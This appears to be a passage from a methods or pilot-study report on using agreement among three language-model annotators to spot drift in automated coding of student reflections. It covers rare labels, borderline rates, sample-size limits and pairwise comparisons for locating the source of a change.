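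The most useful case is a rare activity, evaluating how a patient responded to care. The committee's labels had matched the human ones perfectly on the test set. On the unlabelled texts, agreement among the models fell from 0.84 to 0.53, while entropy and the borderline rate stayed low. The models agreed that the activity was absent from most texts but disagreed about the few where it might be present. The borderline rate misses some of these disagreements because a confident split of two models against one gives a score of 0.67 or 0.33, just outside the borderline range. When a label is rare, disagreement over a handful of texts can also lower alpha sharply, as it can kappa.

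This was a small pilot, with 213 reflections from 16 students. The test set had only 24 reflections, so a single one changes the borderline rate by about four percentage points. The pilot didn't test whether a fall in committee agreement predicts a fall in agreement with people. The method also can't detect mistakes that all the models share, like those in the study of maths tutoring.

It is useful for deciding when to hold the next human check and which texts to include. Comparing the models in pairs can also help find what caused a change. If the first model's agreement with both others drops while those two agree with each other as much as before, the first model has probably changed. If agreement drops in all three pairs together, the new texts are the more likely cause, and running the committee on the frozen items would help confirm this.
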